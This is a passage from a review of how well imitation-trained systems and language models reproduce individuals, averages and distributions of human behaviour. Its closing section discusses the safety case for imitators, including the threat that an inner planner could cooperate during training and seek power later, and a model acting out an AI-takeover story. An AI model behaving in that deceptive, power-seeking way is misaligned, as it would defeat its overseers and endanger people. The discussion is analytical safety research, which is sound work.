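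Datres and colleagues estimated the number of clusters. Five standard simulated benchmarks averaged 1.0 to 1.2 clusters per situation. The tissue-grasping data had about 1.5 when they looked 10 movements ahead and 2.3 when they looked 30 ahead. The number rose because two strategies can begin with the same movements, so a short recording may not show a choice that matters later.

Pan and colleagues suggest that clusters are rare in these benchmarks because the recordings seldom contain the same situation twice. For example, one demonstrator may go left from one position while another goes right from a slightly different one. An imitator can then learn to switch sides as the position changes, without averaging the two. More recordings of exactly the same situation would reveal the disagreement, and Pan and colleagues also show that squared-error training then produces an action between the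 two.

A task with several valid routes may offer a choice only at certain points. Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, describe a navigation task with a choice of route at a junction, but where every path goes through the same narrow gate. Their system adds more randomness where similar past movements led to different next movements in the demonstrations, and acts almost deterministically elsewhere. In four real-world robot tasks, it chose its actions 83% faster than a flow model that used randomness throughout, and had a higher average success rate.

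## How closely current language models match individuals, averages and distributions

People don't always repeat their own answers, so even a very good copy of someone will often fail to match what she said on a particular day. Some researchers therefore ask people the same questions twice, a few weeks apart, and compare a language model's score with how well people agree with their own earlier answers. Without this comparison, it's hard to tell whether a score of 70% is good. But people's agreement with themselves is only a rough ceiling, since always guessing someone's usual answer can match her more often than a perfect copy, whose answers would vary as hers do.

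### Simulating a thousand people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. The study first appeared as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, and its latest version uses a much newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5. Each participant spent about two hours telling an AI interviewer about their life and views, then answered surveys and played economic games for real money.

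The researchers put some or all of this material into the model's prompt and told it to answer as that person. They tested the model on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and withheld the person's own answer to each question.

| Source of the answers | Share matching the person's answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
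| Model given demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by the human figure to get a normalised accuracy. The model with the most information scores 92% on this measure, but always giving the most common answer, which takes no knowledge of the person, scores 75%. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the most common answer and the human figure a model closes. With demographic facts alone it closes about 5% of the gap, and with the interview and surveys about two thirds.

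That is a strong result for imitating individuals, but the interviews contained the answers to about one test question in ten and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. When the researchers removed 80% of each transcript at random, the model's accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

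The extra material didn't help with the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations with the most information were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for every participant was off by 0.28, and participants' own repeat choices differed from their original ones by 0.21. The simulations leaned too far towards the choices that earn the most money. What people said about themselves predicted their other opinions well, but not how they would treat a partner in a game.

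### Digital twins in new studies

A digital twin is a language model that imitates a real person using detailed information about them. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins on questions further from the information the model already had. They based the twins on people's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning and economic preferences, collected in a project led by team member Olivier Toubia. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects ranging from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and compared the 1,784 who did with their twins on 164 outcomes.

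Accuracy was 1 minus the average gap between a twin's answer and the person's, measured as a fraction of the answer scale. A correlation for each outcome showed whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins who did too. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no such relationship.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Average correlation |
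|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model given 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model given the full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins given the full record, about 128,000 characters, were no more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts, within the margin of error. The full record did improve the correlation, but only to about that between height and intelligence, as Peng and colleagues point out. Most of the tests used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better. The highest correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0.

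Twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly even when the people they imitated didn't, because a model told to imitate someone can still use facts that person doesn't know. The twins also reproduced the result of a classic experiment in which people stick with a default option, but not that of a new experiment designed to show the same effect. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included descriptions of the classic experiment. If so, tests based on famous experiments overstate how closely models match people.

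### How a twin can be accurate but unlike its original

Suppose four people rate from 1 to 7 how much control they have over their lives, and two methods predict their answers.

| | Four answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people | 3, 4, 4, 5 | | |
| First method | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Second method | 5, 6, 6, 7 | 0.67 | 1 |

The first method is accurate because nobody is far from the average, but it doesn't distinguish between the four people. Its answers are identical, so their correlation with the real answers is undefined, and Peng and colleagues count it as 0. The second method ranks everyone correctly but is always 2 points too high. Real digital twins are more like the first method, because their answers are usually close but depend too little on which person the twin represents.

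Correlations also depend on how a study calculates them. Peng and colleagues calculate them across different people's answers to one question, while the 2024 version of the interview study calculated them across one person's answers to different questions and reported much higher figures. For example, nearly everyone would rate a free holiday above a parking fine. A model that predicted only this shared preference would do well when correlation is calculated across questions, but would show no correlation across people.

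Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, checked how much of the models' accuracy comes from such general knowledge. In four public datasets, they predicted each person's answer to a question from the average of other people's answers. This baseline uses no information about the person, but it beat the language model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale.

One of the datasets was Toubia's original survey, in which people had answered some questions twice. Their two sets of answers agreed with an accuracy of 81.6, while the baseline scored 75.6 and the twins scored 72.7. Dividing by 81.6 gives a normalised accuracy of 89% for the twins and 93% for the baseline, so the twins' 89% is not evidence that they closely copy each person.

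Unlike the twins, the baseline needs other people's answers to the same question, so a researcher can't use it before asking anyone, which is when a simulation would be most useful. The comparison still shows that accuracy alone is poor evidence that a model has captured an individual.

### What the twins miss

Ahn and colleagues divide each answer into parts. Suppose Ruth rates jazz at 80 out of 100 when the average rating is 60. Perhaps 5 of the 20 extra points come from her habit of rating most things highly, 12 from her liking for jazz, and 3 from her mood that day. The first two parts would show up again if someone asked her later, but the third probably wouldn't.

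In Toubia's survey, people's general tendencies accounted for 6.4% of the variation around the average answers, and their reactions to particular questions accounted for 54.8%. The remaining 38.8% was noise that changed from one occasion to the next. Because no predictor can explain the noise, the twins could have explained at most 61.2% of the variation, but they explained 5.3% of the variation.

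The twins recovered about a third of the stable variation in people's general tendencies, but only about a tenth in their reactions to particular questions. For those reactions, people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%, so the twins' failure doesn't mean that people are too erratic to predict.

Either the records lack the necessary information or the model doesn't use it. Ahn and colleagues fitted a standard regression to the same records, and it explained 15.4% of the variation, nearly three times as much as the twins did. However, the regression was also trained on other people's answers to each question, so its better result doesn't prove that the model failed to use information in the records.

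The subject of the question made a large difference. On ten questions about which policies people supported, the twins recovered 13.4 percentage points of the variation from people's particular reactions, compared with only 0.4 points on the 29 questions outside that task. This helps reconcile the two large studies. A model can apparently use a person's known opinions to predict her opinions on similar subjects, as in the General Social Survey test, but her record helps little with unrelated questions.

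*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that models predicting individuals' answers on two standard surveys, the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, at best tied with simple baselines. One such baseline was looking up the usual answer in the person's demographic group.

### Averages

A model that can't tell people apart may still predict their average answers. Across 133 questions from the digital-twin studies, Ahn and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between the model's average answers and people's, so the model usually gave higher ratings to the statements that people rated higher.

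Even a perfect correlation between averages would be very little evidence about the spread of answers. In this invented example, four people and a model rate how wrong three actions are, from 0 to 10.

| Action | People's ratings | People's mean | Model's ratings | Model's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a white lie | 0, 0, 4, 4 | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
| Eating meat | 1, 1, 9, 9 | 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 |
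| Reading a partner's messages | 6, 6, 10, 10 | 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 |

The means match exactly, so their correlation is 1. But the model never gives a rating that any of the four people gave, and its ratings don't show the sharp disagreement about eating meat.

Real models don't go this far, but their answers are usually too similar to one another. In the digital-twin studies, the twins' answers had a lower standard deviation, a measure of spread, than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Ahn and colleagues put the typical ratio of model to human standard deviation at 0.63. The ratio was 0.58 in Toubia's original survey and 0.49 in a collection of 210 social science experiments.

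The averages are also less exact than a high correlation suggests. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from a sample of about ten people. In the interview study, the difference was 0.31 with demographic facts and 0.16 with interviews and surveys. By the same calculation, 0.16 is about the error from a sample of 40 people, while a new sample of 1,000 would typically be off by about 0.03.

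Experimenters often care more about how much an average changes between conditions. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on their simulated people. The simulations predicted well which effects would be larger, with a correlation of 0.92 across the five. But they exaggerated the effects, typically by a factor of 8.2 when given demographic facts and 4.9 when given the richest information. In one experiment, real participants showed no reliable effect, but the simulations based on demographics did.

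Such errors would cause serious problems for someone using a simulation to plan a study. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so a planner who believed an effect was 4.9 times its true size would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that models reproduced several patterns in how people update their beliefs, but concluded that researchers still need human data to estimate the size of effects.

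### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Early tests of whether models match the whole spread of opinion gave mixed results. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) describes two from 2023. Argyle and colleagues gave a model descriptions of people's backgrounds and got distributions of answers that correlated with those of the matching groups. Santurkar and colleagues built a test called OpinionQA from American survey questions. They found large differences between models' opinions and those of demographic groups, even when they told the models which group to represent.

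How closely a model matches the human distribution depends on how researchers measure the model's distribution. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, models matched human responses to the General Social Survey more closely when they stated percentages (a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.011 to 0.023) than when they gave single answers (0.056 to 0.090).

A model that can describe a population accurately may still sample from it badly. Suppose 70% of people in every demographic group would say yes to a question. A model can state that figure correctly, but if it simulates a hundred people by giving the most likely answer for each, all hundred answers will be yes instead of about 70.

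*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) compares language models' estimates of group opinion with human guesses. The average total variation distance from the real groups was 0.204 when GPT-4 stated percentages, 0.237 when it wrote out a sequence of individual answers, and 0.250 when people guessed. But human guesses are a weak benchmark, since people are known to be bad at guessing what their political opponents think. A second sample from the same group would give a fairer upper limit on accuracy.

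The broadest test is *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), which combines 20 datasets, including OpinionQA, its international counterpart GlobalOpinionQA, moral dilemmas, risky choices and personality tests. A model scores 100 if its distribution matches the human one and 0 if it is no closer than giving every option an equal chance. In its simplest form, the score is 100 × (1 − the model's distance ÷ the equal-chance distance), where both distances are measured from the human distribution.

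For the hundred givers, the equal-chance distance is 0.18. An imitator that gave 0 and 50 in the right proportions but never gave 20 would score 18, while one that always gave 50, the most common amount, would score −200.

The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. These models date from early 2025 or before, and scores rose with model size and general knowledge, so newer models may well do better. Making models reason for longer before answering didn't help, which Hu and colleagues suspect is because it leads to answers more rational than most people's. Models did best on stated opinions and worse on risky choices and moral dilemmas. On conspiracy beliefs and manipulativeness, even the best models' predictions were often further from people's answers than giving every option the same probability would have been.

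For an imitator that acts, the sampled answers matter more than the stated percentages. A developer could have the model state percentages and then pick an answer with a random number generator. This works for one question, but with several, drawing each answer separately (a stepwise draw) produces simulated people whose answers to different questions are unrelated.

Models that answer as a described person make the opposite mistake of giving answers that correlate too strongly with one another. In the interview study, the average strength of the correlation between two survey questions was 0.12 for real participants but 0.36 for people simulated from demographics. A single underlying scale accounted for 14% of the variation in the real answers and 43% in the simulated ones. Real people's answers were less predictable from their politics than the simulated answers were. Adding interviews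 and surveys to the demographics removed roughly 60% of the excess on both measures.

### Identity groups

Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group makes its distribution of answers less accurate on average, at least where groups disagree. Hu and colleagues tested this on questions chosen because the answers varied between groups. Scores fell by 1.2 points when they specified gender, 5.0 when they specified political views and 9.9 when they specified how religious the group was.

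A model can make the members of a group too alike, and it can misjudge how much groups differ. The first error is better known. Hu and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2025) among those who found that models make groups look too homogeneous. Rich personal information didn't fix this in the digital-twin studies. On average, the twins' answers differed by 0.132 of the scale from those of twins built from demographics alone, but by 0.252 from those of the real people.

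The second error can go in either direction. *AI as Respondent* reports on a study in which people and models rated descriptions of families. The models put the influences on people's ratings in roughly the right order but missed a difference between men and women. In the interview study, the simulations instead exaggerated political differences. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 for real participants and 0.57 for people simulated from demographics.

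Park and colleagues also found evidence that enough relevant information can overcome stereotypes. When they simulated people from a short paragraph each had written about themselves, the answers agreed more with a demographic stereotype than with the person, by 15.6 percentage points. When they used interviews and surveys instead, the answers agreed more with the person, by 3.6 points.

A model can simulate some groups less accurately than others because people in those groups answer less consistently. The gap between the most and least accurately simulated political groups was 7.9 points when the model was given demographics and 5.2 points when it was given interviews and surveys. The same groups differed by 5.2 points in how consistently they answered when asked again.

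### What post-training does

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues reported in their roadmap that post-training narrows the range of a model's answers. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) agree in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* but interpret the narrowing differently.

Lake and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones. They drew five answers to each question and measured the share of words that any two answers had in common. The chat model's answers were more alike, with an average overlap of 0.36 on the controversial questions and 0.34 on the open-ended ones, compared with 0.17 and 0.11 for the base model.

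But the chat model's answers to the controversial questions were about eleven times as long as the base model's, and they usually presented both sides, while the base model mostly argued for yes or no. Most of what the base model included and the chat model left out was unhelpful, such as stray computer code. Lake and colleagues conclude that post-training puts into single answers the variety that was previously spread across many, which they describe as a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism. They used another language model, GPT-4, to judge what was helpful, and it may undervalue unusual views because it was trained on preferences similar to the chat model's.

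Their finding is good news for a user who wants to know the arguments, but an Overton reply still doesn't imitate any one respondent. On a multiple-choice survey, one answer also can't include several views.

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions on such questions. Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed, but the gain shrank steadily as they disagreed more, and became a loss above a normalised entropy of about 0.8, on a scale where 0 means everyone agrees and 1 means an equal split. With two options, that is a split of roughly 75 to 25. The hundred givers have a normalised entropy of 0.92, so they are the kind of population that post-training makes models worse at imitating.

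Hu and colleagues estimate that post-training has two opposing effects. It makes models better at following the instruction to simulate a group, which raises their scores by 6.5 points on average, but it also makes their distributions too concentrated, which lowers their scores by 1.7. The comparison favours the post-trained models, because the researchers had them state percentages, which worked much better for them, but read the base models' probabilities directly. A post-trained model's sampled answers would probably match people less well.

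The amount of narrowing also varies between models. In one of the four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predictions from GPT-3, an early base model, had 0.99 of the human spread, though the dataset covered only four political questions. Park and colleagues report that GPT-4o showed little narrowing when they used it to simulate people from demographics, even though it had been through post-training. Post-training tends to narrow a model's answers, but not always by the same amount.

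### Restoring variety

Raising the temperature is one easy way to make a model's answers more varied, but it is hard to make them vary as people's answers do. The Spectrum Tuning models described earlier did this on many tasks by learning from varied human answers. However, further training can also restore the spread while making the answers worse in other ways.

Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on people's answers to the original survey, then tested it on the new studies. According to Ahn and colleagues, this training increased the spread of the model's answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread. Judged by spread alone, the trained model would seem almost human, but the average gap between its mean answers and people's grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points out of 100, and it captured less than half as much of people's reactions to particular questions as it had before training.

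Park and colleagues had more success with Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model with public weights. They trained it on the interviews, surveys and test answers of some participants, then tested it on others. It matched 75.2% of answers on the General Social Survey, up from 69.0% before training and better than Claude Opus 5.5. Training also reduced distortions in the spread of answers and in the links between questions more than prompting did. When they trained the model with demographic facts instead of interviews and surveys, accuracy was only 62.2%. In the economic games, training led the model to predict the same answer for nearly everyone.

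This model had learned from other people's answers to the same questions it was tested on. The benefit can disappear on questions from new studies. Ahn and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained on 170 social science experiments. It explained 7.6% of the variation around the average answers in those experiments, but only 0.7% in 40 experiments it hadn't seen. A model without this training explained 1.8% in the same 40 experiments.

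## What each target says about situations people have not met

Researchers needed human responses to the new experiments to tell that the model trained on 170 experiments did badly on them. In everyday use, an imitator will often be used in situations for which nobody has recorded a human response. Some will be only slightly new, like most middle-game chess positions, and others will be entirely new to everyone.

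### Is there a right answer to copy?

Suppose each of the hundred givers now receives 200 dollars instead of 100. For an imitator of Ruth, the right answer is whatever Ruth would give, which someone can test by handing her 200 dollars. Her record doesn't determine the amount, because on generous days she gave 50 out of 100, which fits both "give 50 dollars" and "give half". A copy that reproduced all her past gifts perfectly could have learned either rule, and would now give 50 or 100 dollars. A later section covers a theorem about how weakly training constrains an imitator in such cases.

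Asking Ruth has limits. She gives nothing on one day in five, so a single test yields only one sample of her behaviour. She may also act differently with real money than she says she would. And someone has to specify the conditions for "what Ruth would do", since she might give one amount on the spot and another after a week's thought or a talk with a friend.

An imitator of the full spread should match the distribution of gifts the population would make, which researchers can estimate from a random sample. If 40% of people would give nothing, an estimate from a hundred people will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. A sample that size can also miss rare responses entirely, and if 1% of people would do something alarming, there is a 37% chance that it includes none of them. The conditions matter here too, especially on subjects people have barely thought about, where a few weeks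 of public discussion could change the whole distribution.

We can't ask an average human what they would do in a new situation, because no such person exists. Suppose 25 of the 45 people who gave 50 dollars did so because it seemed a fair amount, and the other 20 because it was half the total. With 200 dollars to share, those 20 give 100 dollars and everyone else gives the same amount as before, so 40 people give nothing, 15 give 20 dollars and 25 give 50. The most common gift has fallen from 50 dollars to nothing, although nobody has changed their principles. The mean is now 35.50 dollars. If people prefer gifts close to their own, a gift of 20 dollars beats any other amount in a two-way vote.

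So the average has a right answer in a new situation only after someone has chosen a pooling rule. An imitator can't find that answer by extending the old average, because neither "50 dollars" nor "half" is now the most common choice. It has to predict what the different people would do and then pool the predictions.

### Learning an invented language

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) studied how people extend what they have learned to new cases. They taught 25 people an invented language in which instructions stand for rows of coloured circles. "Dax" might mean a red circle and "lug" a blue one. Other words work like functions. "Dax fep" means three red circles, and "kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" means blue, then red. Participants had to work out these rules from 14 examples and then carry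 out 10 new instructions.

People produced exactly the row of circles the rules required 80.7% of the time. Random guessing would succeed only 2.8% of the time, even for a row of two circles. When the correct row was longer than any in the examples, people still got it right 72.5% of the time.

Their mistakes also followed patterns. In about a quarter of the mistakes, people used one circle for each word, as if "fep" or "kiki" were the name of a colour. In 23.3% of the mistakes involving "kiki", the swapping word, they kept the circles in the same order as the words, giving red and then blue for "dax kiki lug".

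Lake and Baroni trained a small neural network on 100,000 practice tasks, each with its own invented language that the network had to work out from the examples in its input. None of the tasks used the language from the human experiment. The answer the network was trained to give was correct in 80% of cases. In the other 20%, it was deliberately wrong, with one of the two types of error people made, each equally likely.

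| | People | Network, answers sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that follow the rules | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| The same, for rows longer than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Mistakes with one circle per word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Mistakes with the swapping word that keep the word order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

These figures come from the most accurate of ten training runs. When that network gave only its most probable answer to each instruction, it was right every time. It can therefore imitate either the spread of human answers or only the most common ones, depending on how its users sample from it. Imitating the most common answers makes it better at the task than people are.

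Lake and Baroni compared models by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities each assigned to every answer people gave, right or wrong, so a model that never makes mistakes scores poorly. A network trained only on correct answers scored −496.9, while the one trained on the mixture scored −358.1. With a little under 220 human answers, this means the second network typically gave each answer nearly twice as much probability as the first.

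The result is a less impressive discovery about generalisation because Lake and Baroni chose the 80/20 mixture to match the human success rate. A hand-written program with the rules built in, which made the same two types of mistake, scored about the same as the network (−357.2). The coin flip may also explain why more than half of the network's mistakes used one circle per word, compared with less than a quarter of people's.

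### When no answer is correct

A second experiment had no correct answers. Without seeing any examples, another 29 people made plausible guesses about the meaning of seven instructions in an unknown language, such as "fep fep" and "fep wif". Seventeen of them used one circle per word, kept the order of the words and gave different words different colours. The other twelve broke this pattern in various ways.

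The network learned from 23 or 24 of these people at a time and then predicted the answers of the rest. It scored −693.1, much better than the −1,008.5 of a hand-written program that followed the three common habits. It also answered the seven instructions in order, with its earlier answers as input, so it could keep each word's meaning consistent, as a fixed draw would.

An imitator of the most common response would miss the twelve people who did something else, though none of them was wrong. Human generalisation here is a distribution with one large cluster and several smaller ones. The review *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* describes a similar pattern when people see a single example of a new type of object and draw more of that type. Their drawings vary a great deal but also share striking features.

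Lake and Baroni also tested their network on people in a new kind of situation, which is harder than predicting new people. If "dax" means red, most people guess that an unknown word, "zup", means something else. In a further experiment with 22 participants, this habit weakened when the examples included words that shared a meaning, or when there were more colours to choose from. Overall, participants followed it 68.2% of the time. The network, which had learned from the first two experiments, followed it almost always (98.0% of the time).

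The network erred in the opposite direction on another habit, keeping circles in the order of the words 66.7% of the time in the new experiment, compared with 93.9% for people. After training on these participants' own answers, the network matched them closely on both habits, at 68.6% and 93.8%, but by then the situation was no longer new to it. The first comparison also put the network at a disadvantage, because it could take the number of available colours into account only by ruling out the missing ones. Lake and Baroni conclude that the network has to be trained on the kinds of generalisation it will need.

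### How new is too new?

Researchers disagree about how far such a network can generalize beyond its training. Lake and Baroni gave it languages containing 26 rules that had not appeared in training, and it applied them correctly more than 99% of the time. But on two standard tests, networks trained by their method failed every time when the answers were longer than in training or the sentences had new, more complex structures.

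Woydt and Wüst (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, argue that the method works, if at all, only under a very narrow definition of the task. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, found that the network performed poorly on rules even slightly outside its training data. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, the philosophers named in both titles, argued that anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John", and that neural networks do not explain why.

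These findings may not conflict with the 99% figure. The 26 rules were new, but Lake and Baroni built them from the same parts as the practice rules, and nobody had to go beyond the maximum length seen in practice. A developer can easily mistake this success for evidence about new kinds of situations. The network is also tiny, with 1.4 million adjustable numbers, so its failures are weak evidence about large language models.

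### Blurry photographs

In the invented language, people's mistakes were useful only for predicting people. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) asked whether human disagreement could also help a system meant only to classify correctly. They used 10,000 tiny photographs from CIFAR10, a standard collection in which each picture belongs to one of ten categories, such as cat, deer or ship. Online workers made 511,400 judgements, about 51 per picture.

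Suppose 33 people call a blurry picture a cat and 18 call it a dog. A classifier trained on the majority label learns only that the picture is a cat, while one trained on the full spread of responses also learns that it looks somewhat like a dog and not at all like a ship. Peterson and colleagues expected this extra information to help most with unfamiliar pictures.

They trained eight types of network both ways and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar collections. The least familiar collection contained animals and objects that only loosely fit the ten categories, such as zebras (counted as horses) and gazelles (counted as deer). The table also gives the penalty used in next-word training, applied here to the correct category.

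| Test pictures | Correct, trained on single labels | Correct, trained on full spread | Penalty, single labels | Penalty, full spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Most distant kind | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Accuracy rose slightly, but it rose in every network and on every collection. The penalty fell by more, mainly because networks trained on the full spread were much less confident when they were wrong. They were also about 5% better at putting the right category second. That is useful to a system that can ask for help when it is unsure.

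Peterson and colleagues also attacked the networks by making small changes to the pictures that were calculated to cause errors. After a one-step attack, the penalty was roughly half as large for networks trained on human labels. Their accuracy was higher in five of the eight types of network, with the largest gain from 17% to 29%, but lower in two. Training on human labels also slowed a stronger attack that adjusted each picture repeatedly, but accuracy still fell to 1%, compared with 0% for the other networks.

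It is less clear that the benefit depends on human disagreement about each picture. On newly collected photographs, one type of network, PyramidNet, had a penalty of 0.38 with single labels and 0.35 with detailed human labels for individual pictures. The penalty was lower still, at 0.32, with cruder labels that were the same for every picture in a category. The label for c、ats, for example, was based on how often people confused cats with each of the other categories. In several other types of network, the detailed labels did slightly better than the crude ones. Their advantage was clearer in predicting people's judgements of further CIFAR10 pictures, where PyramidNet's penalty was 0.28 with detailed labels and 0.36 with crude ones.

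The tests on distant pictures also scored networks against the correct category, not people's answers. They are evidence that training on the full spread of human responses helps a classifier label unfamiliar pictures correctly, but not that the classifier reproduces the spread of human responses to them. Testing that would require asking another group of people about those pictures.

### What might a model of many people learn?

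A language model learns from a vast number of people, so what it does in a new situation may depend on how it stores what it learned from them. The online post *what kinds of algorithms do multi human imitators learn*, co-written with Joar Skalse, lists five ways a model might do this. One of its examples is a prompt that seems to come from a Zen Buddhist Trump supporter, when every Trump supporter in the training data was Christian.

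| Hypothesis | What the model has learned | What it does with the new combination |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | A separate model of each person or subculture, selected to fit the prompt | Blends familiar people, and still resembles a typical human |
| Space of minds | A map of kinds of people, where each position sets what someone knows and believes | Depends on whether the map has a sensible position for the combination |
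| Constrained superhuman | One idealised reasoner, plus memorised limits for particular groups | May lack the right limits, and so show more ability than such a person has |
| Meta-reasoner | General knowledge of people and the world, used to work out what this writer knows, believes and feels | Reasons through both sets of views to a realistic answer |
| Super-psychologist | A highly capable reasoner with its own grasp of maths or history, which also works out what the writer would say | Much the same as the meta-reasoner |

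The post gives the predictions for the lookup table and the last two hypotheses. The other two predictions are less direct inferences from what the models would have learned.

On familiar prompts, all five could produce the same text. Someone who wanted an imitator to stay humanlike in strange circumstances would find the lookup table the most reassuring. The super-psychologist is closer to the alien actress in the uploading essay, since something more capable is playing the human character. A later section covers what further training could bring out of each.

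All of this is speculation, as the post states at the top. The post followed less than an hour's work on the subject, and it describes each hypothesis as probably wrong as it stands. A real model may also combine several of these hypotheses, for example by memorising famous writers and reasoning about everyone else.

### Unusual combinations of traits

Researchers have since tested how language models handle unlikely combinations of traits. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) gives the example of a climate activist who opposes phasing out coal because she worries about the stability of the electricity grid. Most people with her background would support the phase-out, so a model that relies on what is typical would predict her answer incorrectly.

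*Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) measured how reliably models would express the views of people they were told to imitate. The models were on average 9.7% less steerable towards people with an unlikely combination of traits than towards people whose traits usually go together. The difference was largest for political views. The paper suggests that the difference arises because models generalise too much from a person's demographic group.

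That fits the lookup table better than the meta-reasoner, since a model that reasoned well about each writer should have little trouble imitating an activist whose reasons it has learned. But a model that could only replay familiar types would probably show a gap larger than about 10%. The models are several generations old, and post-training may have caused some of the gap, though the interview study found a related fault in a much newer model, whose simulated people had opinions that followed their politics too closely.

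A model also can't safely add up the effects of separate traits. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) cites research in which traits interacted when combined, so how a model imitates Buddhists and how it imitates Trump supporters may not be enough to predict how it imitates a Buddhist Trump supporter.

A more direct test would be to remove everyone with a particular combination of traits from the training data, then compare the model's answers with those of real people who have that combination. If the model had learned a lookup table, its answers should err towards those of the most similar group left in the training data. Its errors should be small and show no consistent direction if it had learned to reason about people in general. Developers could run this test on a small model, but they would have to make sure the data contained no trace of the combination.

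Errors of this kind do the most damage to an imitator of one person, because almost everyone is unusual in some respect.

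## Which target the safety argument for imitation needs

Most errors in imitating people do little harm. Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitator would probably never make an error as large as taking total control over humanity and then letting everyone die. Their reasons are that no human has ever gained such control, and that very few people who had it would accept human extinction.

The safety argument is that a faithful imitator won't cause a disaster that the humans it imitates wouldn't cause. Cohen and Hutter don't extend it to systems that plan over the long term and learn to be as competent as possible. They think such systems could well cause extinction, and they want regulators to restrict them without burdening imitators.

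### One premise about everyone, one about the tail

The first premise covers every person who has ever lived, so it is true of Ruth and of anyone a fixed draw could pick. But it only describes what people did with the abilities they had. In a 2024 online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, a commenter named Matthew objected that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody could, so there is no evidence about what people would do if they could. He said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take 10 trillion dollars without broad consent, given the chance. Another participant replied that people have less and less use for extra wealth and usually gain power gradually, so a good imitator would do the same. Matthew answered that the slow pace, too, reflects people's abilities rather than their wishes.

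Matthew seems right about the evidence. He still accepted the paper's conclusion because he doubts that imitation would give a system godlike abilities. Cohen and Hutter rely on a similar point. They discuss the objection that an imitator might continue a story about an AI that takes over the world, and act out the plot. They reply that human authors can't write a plan that would work in reality, so an imitator of those authors couldn't either. This reply works only if the imitator is no more capable than the people it copies. A fixed draw meets that condition, but an imitator that pools many people's skill may not.

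The second premise concerns a position that nobody has ever been in. If one person in a million would accept extinction, "very few" would still mean about 8,000 people alive today. The premise is therefore about people whose behaviour is rare. An imitator of the most common response leaves their behaviour out of any single choice, while an imitator of the full spread reproduces it as often as it occurs in the population. An imitator of one person would behave this way only if that person would.

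### Could the imitator contain a planner?

The usual objection is that a system can copy people well in training without being a faithful imitator. To predict people, it might need an internal planner that decides what to think about. This planner might have its own aims, and could cooperate during training and seek power later.

Cohen and Hutter answer six versions of this objection. Their main reply is that such a planner would exist only because it helps predict the next human action. Nothing it did in training would have a visible effect beyond that prediction, so the simplest view of the world that fit its experience would be one in which its choices affect only the computation around it. It would have no reason to believe it could act on anything outside that computation.

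Cohen and Hutter also argue that training would gradually remove a planner that stayed inactive until it had an opportunity to act. During training, its only useful job would be to approve the output of whatever part of the network predicts people, and a component that approved everything would do that equally well. They admit that this second reply isn't decisive, because it depends on how developers build the network.

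If both replies succeed, they establish that the imitator matches its target. They don't establish that the target is safe.

### A limit on the risk of disaster

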